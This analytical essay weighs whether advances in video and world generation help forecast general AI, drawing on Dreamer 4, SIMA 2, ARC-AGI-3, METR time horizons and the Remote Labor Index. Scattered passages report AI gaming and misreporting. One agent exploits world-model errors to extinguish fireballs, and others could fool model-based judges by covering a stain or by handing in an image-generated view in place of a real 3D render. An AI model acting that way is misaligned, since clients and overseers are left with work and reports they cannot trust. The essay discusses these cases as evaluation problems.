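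If the copy that learned to generate came out clearly ahead, later progress in video would deserve a higher likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, if generative training improves general reasoning, a striking new generator is 1.5 times as likely to appear if general AI is near as if it isn't. If generative training doesn't improve general reasoning, she thinks the generator is equally likely either way. If she gives a 10% chance that it does, her likelihood ratio for the generator is about 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.05. If the experiment raised that chance to 60%, the ratio would be about 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1, or 1.3. If she started with a 20% chance of general AI by 2030, seeing the generator would raise her estimate to about 21% before the experiment and nearly 25% after it.

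## Do generated environments produce more general agents?

DeepMind's case for Genie 3 as a stepping stone to general AI depends on whether agents that practise in generated worlds become better at other things. Experiments show that skills can carry over from a generated game to the game it imitates, but they provide much less evidence about whether such practice makes an agent more general.

### The training loop

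Training an agent in a generated environment usually takes four steps:

1. Developers record people or agents acting in some environment, and train a world model on the recordings.
2. The agent chooses an action, the world model generates the next moment, and the agent chooses again.
3. A reward function scores what happens, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.
4. Developers put the resulting policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, into the original environment and measure how well it does.

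Only the last step shows whether the agent learned something true of the original environment.

In *World Models* (2018, not the later survey of the same name), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber asked whether an agent could learn "inside of its own dream". They tested this with a version of the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs. Their model predicted a compressed description of the next frame and whether the player would die in it. They report in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) that an agent trained only in this model survived an average of 1,092 time steps in the original game, above the required 750.

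### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tested DeepMind's Dreamer 4 on a much harder game, Minecraft. The agent had to find diamonds, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play and did not play the game itself until the test.

The researchers first trained the world model on the recordings. They then added components that predict which action a player would take and whether a task has just been completed. Finally, the agent practised. Each practice run started from a recorded moment and continued in the world model, with the agent choosing the actions. The program valued each moment *t* of the run with the formula

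*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γ*[(1 − *λ*)*v*ₜ + *λR*ₜ₊₁]

Here *r*ₜ is the predicted reward, *v*ₜ is the agent's estimate of the rewards still to come, and *λ* sets how much the program relies on the rest of the run rather than on that estimate. Training made the action more likely if *R*ₜ was higher than *v*ₜ, meaning things had gone better than expected, and less likely if it was lower.

The remaining number, *γ*, was 0.997, so a reward lost half its weight with every 230 frames or so of delay, about 11.5 seconds of play. A diamond 20 minutes away would have counted for almost nothing. Hafner and colleagues instead trained the agent on 20 smaller tasks. During the test, a fixed sequence of prompts led it from one task to the next, so it did not have to work out the overall plan.

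In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. Another agent, built on Google's language and image model Gemma 3 and trained to imitate the relevant recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

The most useful comparison is between Dreamer 4 before and after it practiced in a generated world. Practice made it faster and more successful, and it improved most on the items hardest to get. This is good evidence that what an agent learns in a generated world can carry over to the original world.

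Even without practice, the version of Dreamer 4 that only imitated people did better than the Gemma agent, although Gemma had far more general training. Hafner and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn things from predicting video that help them act. But Dreamer 4's world model had also trained on all the recordings of this game, whereas the Gemma agent had trained on only the relevant parts, so the comparison is weak evidence of what models learn from video in general.

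Generated practice wasn't necessary for finding diamonds, either. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the previous Dreamer found them without any human recordings, within 100 million steps in the actual game. At 20 steps a second, that is about eight weeks of continuous play. Replacing that much real practice would be far more useful for a robot, which can break things while it learns, than for a Minecraft agent.

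Dreamer 4 was also trained and tested in the same game, Minecraft. It improved at that game, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it improved at anything else.

### SIMA 2 in Genie 3's worlds

SIMA 2 comes closer to a test of generality. Its predecessor only acted in Genie 3's worlds, but SIMA 2 also trained in them (*SIMA 2*, 2025).

The new agent, SIMA 2, is a small Gemini model that sees the screen and operates a keyboard and mouse. It learned to act in ten programmed environments, including the games *Valheim* and *No Man's Sky*, first by imitating people and then by trial and error. The training made a large difference, because the same Gemini model without it succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks in those environments. SIMA 2 could also do some tasks in games left out of its training. In *Minecraft*, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, though Gemini's own training data probably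 included a great deal of text about the game.

The team then tested SIMA 2 in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3. The agent could find its way to named objects there, although it had learned to act entirely in programmed games and research environments. The team had not yet used Genie 3 to train it.

In the next experiment, SIMA 2 trained in cities generated by Genie 3. One Gemini model proposed tasks, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and another scored SIMA 2's attempts from 0 to 100. The agent trained on these scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the tasks in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom, though it had not trained in those landscapes.

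SIMA 2 learned in cities and improved in forests, which is real but quite narrow generalisation. The tasks were mostly navigation, and Genie 3 generated both the cities and the forests, so SIMA 2 might partly have learned patterns specific to Genie 3's worlds. Gemini provided both the rewards and the final scores. If it tended to overrate a certain way of moving, the agent could have learned to move that way and scored higher without getting better at the tasks. The SIMA team calls the experiment a "preliminary working example" and presents the physical world as a future aim.

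Learning to act also made the model worse at other tasks. After its training in the programmed environments, SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15% lower on a mathematics test and almost 20% lower on a test of graduate-level science. The SIMA team describes these losses as minor, but the drop in science is large for an agent meant to become more general. A larger model or a different mix of training data might avoid the losses, but there is no sign in SIMA 2's results that practice in 3D worlds improves reasoning in text.

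### Robots and cars

Robots offer a better test of whether a generated environment matches reality, because people can set up the same scene on a real table. Google DeepMind's robotics team ran this test on a large scale in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They trained the video generator Veo 2 further on recordings of two-armed robots. The system then used the first view from a robot's four cameras and the robot's planned movements to generate what the cameras would show next.

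The team ran eight versions of a robot policy in this simulator and on real robots. In the main test, each version attempted 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting a brown bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. People watched the eight-second videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated how often each one succeeded.

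The team also edited the scenes to add a soft toy, a coloured cloth or an unfamiliar object to pick up, then recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would hurt performance least and unfamiliar objects most. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.86.

For each condition, the team identified the other conditions that the simulator had ranked on the wrong side of it, and recorded the largest real difference between it and any of them. These differences averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the conditions that the simulator misordered were generally almost equally hard.

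The simulator also revealed dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and left scissors inside a laptop when told to close it. The real robot made the same mistakes when the team repeated the scenes with props. More than 1,600 real trials support these results, so this is the strongest evidence here that a media generator can be useful for physical work.

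However, the team used the simulator only to test policies. The eight versions had been trained on recordings of real robots, so they had not learned to exploit Veo's errors. Training in the simulator would favour any action that produced a false success, and there can be many such actions even in a simulator that ranks ordinary policies well.

Developers of self-driving cars use world models in a similar way. The robotics team cites GAIA-3, in which the British company Wayve uses a world model and edited scenes to evaluate safety. Generated environments probably suit driving better than cooking, because a car has few controls and driving well means avoiding contact with other objects. Cooking consists largely of contact between objects, and the robotics team found that Veo had trouble simulating contact, especially when the objects were small. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere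 while the robot was handling something else.

### False successes, short memories and unclear rewards

Agents have exploited the errors of world models from the start. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how an agent built by Ha and Schmidhuber learned to extinguish approaching fireballs in a generated game, which is impossible in the real one. The agent had found movements that made the world model err, and this worked as well as dodging.

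Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the model's predictions more random, so that the same trick would not always work. Dreamer 4 has other safeguards. Training penalises the agent for straying too far from how people play, which keeps it away from strange actions whose results were not in the world model's training data. The world model was also trained on ordinary recordings rather than a selection of successful ones, because a model trained mostly on successes might predict that everything turns out well.

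These safeguards make an agent less likely to discover a strategy that no person has tried, because they keep it close to human play. AlphaZero could look for such strategies because its simulator of Go had no errors to exploit.

Generated worlds are also hard to keep consistent. If each second had a 1% chance of an error that would spoil the task, 92% of eight-second trials would avoid such an error, compared with 55% of one-minute trials and about 0.2% of ten-minute trials. Dreamer 4's world model could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed without reason.

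Dreamer 4 largely avoided long simulations because its practice runs could start from any recorded moment and it estimated the rewards that would come after a run ended. But this works only if people have already recorded every important stage of the task. If nobody has recorded a job from beginning to end, developers would need a world model that stays accurate for much longer.

The range of actions a model accepts is also a limit, though one that is easier to overcome. Hafner and colleagues could not include Genie 3 in their comparison of Minecraft models because it accepted only camera movements and a general "interact" button. Their own model accepted mouse and keyboard input, and a person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In Oasis, the next best model, the player could complete five. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis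 tended to fill in large structures that the player had not built.

A world model can learn what actions do from relatively few examples. When Hafner and colleagues removed the record of players' actions from all but 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model kept 85% of the benefit on one measure of accuracy and all of it on another. It could also apply what it had learned about actions in Minecraft's ordinary landscape to two very different regions, for which it had seen video but no actions. Future models might therefore learn mostly from internet video and need only a small amount of data from a robot.

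Reward may be the hardest part of a generated environment to supply. In the games SIMA 2 trained on, a program could often check success by reading a message on the screen. A generated world has no score and no hidden record of where everything is, so a person or a model must judge success from the images. Gemini can probably tell whether an agent has reached a red mushroom, but it would have more trouble judging whether a kitchen is clean. An agent might earn a high score by covering a stain with a plate instead of cleaning it.

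### Programmed and checkable environments

Developers can also train agents on existing software, games and tools that follow fixed rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of AI tests, argues that reasoning models can automate any field if the underlying model knows enough about it and answers can be checked exactly. Programming often meets both conditions, and tests can check code by running it.

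Software has an advantage over any generated world because an agent that practises programming uses the same languages and tools it will use at work, so hardly anything has to transfer from an imitation to the real thing. The tests of the agent's code can still be poor, and agents can exploit those too, but a developer who notices can write a better test.

Programmed environments can also be very fast. The ARC Prize Foundation built its own game engine to produce at least 1,000 frames a second. Dreamer 4's world model, which Hafner and colleagues designed for speed, produces 21 frames a second on a powerful graphics processor. The comparison favours the foundation's engine, because its games are coloured grids, while Dreamer 4 simulates Minecraft, a detailed 3D world. But a grid may be enough for teaching an agent to explore and plan.

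The disadvantage is the work involved. The foundation set up a small game studio for its test and found that inventing a new game was often harder than programming it. It also notes that collecting knowledge of a field and building checks for it is expensive. Genie, by contrast, can produce a new place from a sentence. Developers therefore have to choose between many approximate worlds and fewer exact ones, though for office work many exact worlds already exist.

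### The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores

The foundation's test, also called ARC-AGI-3, shows how far agents have come in learning unfamiliar interactive tasks. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and receives no instructions, not even about how to win. The player must explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and carry out a plan. Members of the public can solve every game in the test the first time they encounter it.

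The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in 10 actions and the agent takes 20, the agent gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. If it takes 100, it gets 1%, so blind trial and error scores almost nothing.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for that model. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

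The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the system condensed long histories. These features make a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game with similar features, whereas no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up. The 62.7% is therefore the fairer figure to compare with other models' scores, and it is still a very large rise in half a year.

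With its memory features on, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. It kept notes on positions, rules and plans in its own compact notation. One line, for example, recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and the direction the player faced. When ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze game, added programs for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened.

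Astra thus built a world model of each new game in symbols and code. This supports the view that an agent can learn to predict and control an unfamiliar environment without generating pictures of it. The games also test generality better than Dreamer 4's diamond task does, because they were hidden from Astra's developers and Astra had to learn each one during the test.

The result doesn't show which kind of training was responsible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment without listing the data or the environments. Video or generated worlds may have contributed, as may large numbers of games made to resemble the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes models were trained on material resembling its two earlier tests, whether by accident or design. During one of those tests, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's number code for colours, although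 nobody had given it the code.

The foundation deliberately made the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation less effective. If lookalike games do explain much of Astra's score, the score is weaker evidence of general ability. It would still be a success for programmed environments, but it would not be evidence that realistic video was important.

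ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is general AI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. They are also still expensive for a machine to play. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The cost matters because HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people as well as better.

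### Physical work and cognitive work

Practice in generated environments matters more if general AI has to do physical work, so evidence about robots can change forecasts that define general AI to include physical work without changing others.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will match people at all work done on a computer by 2032. If that happens, she thinks there is a 30% chance that robots will also match people at physical work by then. Her forecast for general AI that must do both is 0.40 × 0.30, or 12%. She then learns that robots trained mainly in generated kitchens work well in real ones, and raises the 30% to 45%. Her forecast for general AI rises to 18% if it must do both kinds of work, but stays at 40% if it only has to do computer work.

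She would have reason to raise the 40% if practice in generated worlds also made an agent better at something like accounting or proving theorems. Some transfer is possible, since exploring and planning are useful in many jobs. SIMA 2's lower scores in mathematics, science and coding are weak evidence against it.

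## Can trends and benchmarks in media generation date general AI?

Trends in generated media, such as the length of a clip or of a session in an interactive world, cannot be used to date general AI. A common way to forecast a technology is to plot its past progress and extend the line until it crosses some threshold. But the media trends are not steady enough to extend, and there is no reason to think general AI arrives at a particular point on them.

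### A two-hour session by August 2026

In December 2024, *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) showed interactive worlds that mostly lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Eight months later, Genie 3 could keep a session going for a few minutes. If these figures are taken as 15 and 180 seconds, session length grew twelvefold. That is about 3.6 doublings (log₂ 12), or one every 2.2 months. A two-hour session is 40 times as long as a three-minute one, which requires another 5.3 doublings. At the same pace, these would take 12 months, and two-hour sessions would arrive in about August 2026.

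The trend did not hold. Genie 4's reported limit in October 2026 was two minutes, a sixtieth of the predicted two hours. A session might run longer, but a world that becomes inconsistent after two minutes isn't the two-hour environment that the calculation predicted.

The forecast was also fragile from the start. Genie 2 could stay consistent for up to a minute, although most of the published examples were shorter, and "a few minutes" could mean two or five. Reasonable readings of the same two announcements give very different dates:

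| Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Doubling time | Two-hour session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 minutes | 1.6 months | March 2026 |
| 15 seconds | 3 minutes | 2.2 months | August 2026 |
| 20 seconds | 2 minutes | 3.1 months | February 2027 |
| 60 seconds | 3 minutes | 5.1 months | November 2027 |
| 60 seconds | 2 minutes | 8.0 months | July 2029 |

Visual memory gives an even later date. If it grew from one minute in Genie 3, as Parker-Holder and Fruchter reported, to two minutes in Genie 4, it doubled in 14 months. At this rate, it would reach two hours in about 2033.

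The Genie 2 and Genie 3 announcements also described somewhat different achievements. The Genie 2 examples came from a full-sized model that did not run in real time; a faster version did, but its pictures were worse. Genie 3 was DeepMind's first world model to allow real-time interaction at full quality, so the company had improved both speed and length. A laboratory can trade one for the other, which a plot of length alone would not show.

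A steady doubling of session length is also doubtful for technical reasons. Small errors build up from frame to frame, and the history the model has to process keeps growing. At 24 frames per second, one minute contains 1,440 frames and two hours contain 172,800. But a world written as code could track a water level for two hours as easily as for two minutes. Session length could therefore stall for years or jump suddenly, and neither would be much evidence about progress towards general AI.

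### Clip length and quality ratings

The length of video clips is even less helpful. OpenAI's first Sora made clips of up to a minute in February 2024. In 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 produced up to 30 seconds in one pass, and Google's Gemini Omni Flash made clips of 4 to 12 seconds. Companies probably chose lengths that suited their costs and customers and put their effort into sound, control and picture quality, so shorter clips don't necessarily mean that video generation got worse.

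Quality scores can be just as erratic. On the original Physics-IQ test, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025 and 12.7 in April 2026. Extending a straight line through those two scores would implausibly predict a score of zero within about three months.

Ratings based on side-by-side votes have a different weakness, which is that they only compare generators with one another. People choose the better of two generators' outputs, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a rating for each generator. If every new generator beats the last by the same margin, the top rating rises steadily for as long as companies release new ones. But unless human work is rated too, the scale has no point that marks human-level quality.

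Even if clip length grew perfectly steadily, the trend would not show when general AI will arrive, because nobody knows what length would indicate it. A generator could produce two hours of waves breaking on a beach without being able to plan anything.

METR, which measures how well AI systems handle long tasks, found a similar problem with tests of video understanding in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes long and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated from this slow decline and calculated that the model's accuracy would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. This does not mean that Gemini 1.5 Pro could do about 17 hours of human work.

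Irrelevant footage might have explained the weak relationship between video length and performance, so METR also tried a benchmark of 3,000 questions that marks which parts of each video contain the answer. GPT-4o-mini did about as well when those parts were long as when they were short. METR suspects that answering questions about a longer video doesn't usually require more steps of reasoning. The same is probably true of making videos. Extending a clip of someone walking down a street from ten seconds to a minute adds few decisions, though extending a clip of a chess game might add several.

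### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's own trend uses the length of a task, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. If a person needs time *t* for a task and the model's horizon is *h*, the predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%. The number *β* describes how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6 on METR's main tasks, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon should therefore complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

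The tasks used to calculate the horizon come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They are self-contained, and a program can check the results. *METR Time Horizons*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the three sets of tasks as research engineering, harder software engineering, and shorter jobs that involve operating software. Neither organisation lists image, video or world generation among the fields covered.

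To turn horizons into a date, a forecaster has to choose a target and a pace. Suppose she thinks an AI that can do a month of a person's work, about 167 hours, would be close to general AI. Starting from 16 hours, it would need 3.4 more doublings. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time since 2019 is 196 days, or just over six months, so this would take not quite two years. METR had earlier suggested that the pace might have quickened to a doubling every four months in 2024, which would shorten the time to about 14 months.

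Both her target and her starting point are open to question. METR warns that even a horizon of a full working day would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. Since May 2026 it has also warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Her calculation does not use the realism of generated video, so even a flawless new video model would not change the date unless she had a separate reason to think it would speed up the doublings.

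In 2025 METR also checked whether its trend held outside its own tasks, by estimating horizons from nine existing benchmarks:

| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Pace of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | Doubling every 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not directly comparable | Doubling about every 20 months |
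| Video understanding | No meaningful horizon | Not estimated |

Progress was at least exponential in every field for which METR could estimate a trend, but levels and speeds varied widely. Computer use was behind software by a factor of fifty, or 5.6 doublings, which is a lag of about two years if each doubling takes four months. Self-driving, the only physical activity in the comparison, improved several times more slowly than most of the others. METR cautions that many of the estimates are based on little data, and all nine benchmarks predate the models of 2026.

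None of the nine benchmarks METR analyzed tested image or video generation. If METR could find a suitable measure, progress there might well turn out to be exponential too, but that would not change the measured rate of progress in self-driving.

Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives an example of how uneven AI's abilities can be. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds, people succeeded about 73% of the time and the best AI systems of the day just over 40%. Systems with time horizons of well over an hour on METR's tasks were therefore still failing many tasks that take people a couple of minutes. Yet AI could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read. Image models add to this unevenness, since they can produce in seconds a scene that would take an illustrator a day.

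### Image generation in a definition of general AI

Media generation can also affect a timeline if the definition of general AI includes it. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and a large team that includes Gary Marcus define general AI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They based their 100-point score on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from statistical analyses of many tests, and gave ten broad abilities 10 points each.

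Generating images and short videos is worth 3 of the 100 points, within the 10 for visual processing. The sample tasks are simple, such as generating a picture of a golden retriever playing in a park, a diagram of photosynthesis, or a short video of somebody typing. Natural speech and conversation are worth another 3 points. Making a film or an interactive world earns no points.

GPT-4 scored 27 overall, with no points for visual generation. GPT-5 scored 57, including 2 of the 3 points available for visual generation. Visual generation therefore contributed 2 of the 30 points gained between the two models, and a perfect image and video generator could have raised GPT-5's score only to 58. Once a system can do the listed tasks, making its output more realistic does not raise its score.

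Of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked, 23 were in three other abilities, and it had not improved on GPT-4 in any of them. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something and retain it for a later session. They also tied on speed and on retrieving stored knowledge without making things up.

This makes the total a poor basis for extrapolation. A rise of 30 points in about two and a half years is about 12 points a year, which would bring the score from 57 to 100 in early 2029. But if each ability kept improving at its own rate, long-term memory storage would stay at zero and no model would ever reach 100. A breakthrough in memory could also add the missing 10 points almost at once. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and newer models presumably score higher, but extrapolating from their totals would have the same problem.

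The weights are also open to dispute. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system could earn 9 points for speed while being unable to retain new information, and he doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. A forecaster who shares his worry might multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root instead of adding them. A zero for memory would then make the total zero, no matter how well the system could draw.

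Requiring visual generation of this kind is also slightly odd when the standard is a well-educated adult. Most adults could sketch a dog, but hardly any could produce a photorealistic image of one, let alone a video. Dropping the requirement would leave 97 points to distribute instead of 100, which would barely change a forecast of when general AI will arrive.

### The Remote Labor Index

Media matter far more in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the same circle of researchers. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 freelance projects for it, most of them from people who work through the online marketplace Upwork. Each project consists of a client's brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9. The projects cost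 just under $144,000 in total.

An AI system receives the brief and the files and must deliver the finished product. Three people then judge independently whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's work, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including animation, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. Musical composition alone makes up about 6%, or roughly 14 projects. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, say most of the tasks require multimedia output, which they attribute to a practical rule that judges be able to see or hear the result in a web viewer. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects,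 and most legal work because it involved private information. Media's large share therefore reflects what was practical and informative to test, and is considerably higher than its share of remote work as a whole.

At the launch in October 2025, the best system, the agent Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects (six). Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI systems' work and missing parts in 35.7%. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. The few successful projects were mostly creative work, such as sound effects for a retro video game, logos and advertising images.

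In 2025, image generators could satisfy some paying clients, but AI failed at almost everything else in the benchmark. A forecaster who judged by the quality of AI-made logos would have badly overestimated how much remote work AI could do.

The Index also mixes the abilities of several models. In one of the original set-ups, the main model could call on separate generators for images, speech and video. The video generator was a preview of Google's Veo 3, and Brand and Burnham point out that the main model inherited its weaknesses, including garbled text. With this kind of set-up, a better video generator could raise the score even if the main model had not improved.

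By July 2026, scores were much higher. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter had put the top score at 16.1% (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*). That figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22.

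Part of the rise came from more generous test conditions. The original computer-use system had an hour per project by default, and the average attempt cost $2.34. The 2026 systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI agent also criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. But Opus 4.5 already had more software and time than the first systems and scored only about 4%, so better models probably explain much of the increase.

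A forecaster could extend this trend too, using odds because percentages can't grow exponentially past 100. The odds rose sevenfold in nine months, from 0.026 (a score of 2.5%) to 0.188 (15.8%). If the odds kept growing at that rate, the best system would reach 50% in about March 2027 and 90% around the start of 2028.

This is a better forecast than the one for Genie, because people's finished work provides a fixed standard and a passing score is meaningful to a client. But it still relies on only two points, and the equipment changed between them. Even a score of 100% would not establish general AI. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the Index leaves out teamwork, projects that need conversation with the client, and all physical work. Brand and Burnham add that its tasks are tidy and self-contained, and they expect high scores to mean that people delegate more of their work, not that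 whole jobs disappear.

The Index also does not support the kind of time horizon METR uses, because a model's success rate on these projects does not fall as the time a person needs goes up, and may even rise slightly. In media-heavy work, human time is a poor guide to difficulty. The Center for AI Safety mentions transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as jobs that are quick for a professional but still beyond AI, while current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

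One of the 2026 projects shows how a good picture can mislead a judge. A client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic views of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive view, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file.

The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to agree with human judges on earlier models. It then estimated an automation rate of 17.9% for GPT-5.5, where human judges found 6.25%, and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, where they found 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center attributes the inflated figures to the judge's poor command of professional software, which keeps it from checking whether work that looks good is also sound underneath. People who try to guess from a demonstration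 video how close general AI is face much the same difficulty, and they usually don't have the underlying files to inspect.

### Whether the abilities rise together

Media trends could still be useful if the developers of the best image and video generators also tended to build the most capable general systems. Media quality would then be a rough gauge of general ability, even if nobody knew exactly how the two were connected.

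Comparing developers gives this idea little support. Anthropic sells no image or video generator, yet its Fable 5 led the Remote Labor Index, a test made up largely of media projects, in July 2026. The tools the Center for AI Safety mentions include conventional programs, such as Blender for 3D work and Kdenlive for video editing. An AI that can write code and operate software well can evidently get further with such projects than its maker's lack of media generators would suggest.

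Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks AI agents on 122 professional tasks from 55 branches of industry. Google, which makes both Veo and Genie, is first with Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9%. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 each scored 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.6%. The order means little, because only four tasks separate first place from fourth and the systems ran in different software. But Google, which has world-leading video research, and Anthropic, which has no video product, got almost the same result. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, is seventh.

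The comparison covers only a few companies, and they differ in many other ways. Anthropic may have video research that it does not release. Still, the quality of a company's videos seems unlikely to be a good gauge of its general models when Anthropic, one of the leaders, has released no videos to judge.

Media quality and general ability have risen together, but this is weak evidence of a connection because any two things that grow steadily will appear closely related. A growing child's height, for example, also rose alongside METR's time horizons between 2024 and 2026. It would be stronger evidence if unexpected leaps in one ability tended to accompany unexpected leaps in the other.

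The inputs that video and language models share could produce such a pattern without either ability causing the other. Suppose a laboratory's ability in media, *V*, and its general ability, *G*, each depend on something they share and something of their own:

*V* = *C* + *v*

*G* = *C* + *g*

Here *C* stands for the shared computing power, data and skill, while *v* and *g* stand for everything specific to each kind of model, such as a better way to compress video. If the three vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between *V* and *G* is 0.5, even though neither affects the other.

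Suppose a laboratory releases a video model that is one point better than a forecaster expected. She can't tell whether *C* or *v* is responsible, so on average she should attribute half a point to each and raise her estimate of *G* by half a point. If the laboratory then announces exactly how much computing power and data it has, and she has a good idea of its skill, she knows *C*. The surprise must have come from *v*, so she should lower her estimate of *G* back to where it was. Video is therefore more informative when a laboratory is secretive than when a forecaster can measure the shared resources directly.

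The same equations show why improving one ability need not improve the other. If the laboratory hires fifty experts in video compression, *v* rises and its clips improve, but *G* stays the same. An outsider who sees only the clips cannot distinguish this from a rise in *C*.

The two abilities can also diverge because they share resources. In the equations, more computing power is assumed to help both, but a company with a fixed amount has to divide it between them. When OpenAI closed Sora, *V* fell while *G* gained resources. A forecaster who used the company's video products to gauge its general ability would have mistaken the closure for a setback.

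## What expert surveys, forecasting platforms and markets show

People who forecast general AI directly can take media progress into account without assuming that it follows a steady trend. The longest record of such forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The researchers expected AI to produce convincing songs and videos well before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the summer of 2022, a few months after DALL-E 2 appeared, their forecast date for HLMI was almost the same as in 2016. It then moved 13 years earlier during the period when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

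### How the AI Impacts surveys arrive at a date

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, which surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Later rounds repeated most of the questions and, from 2023, covered six conferences and journals. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

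| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

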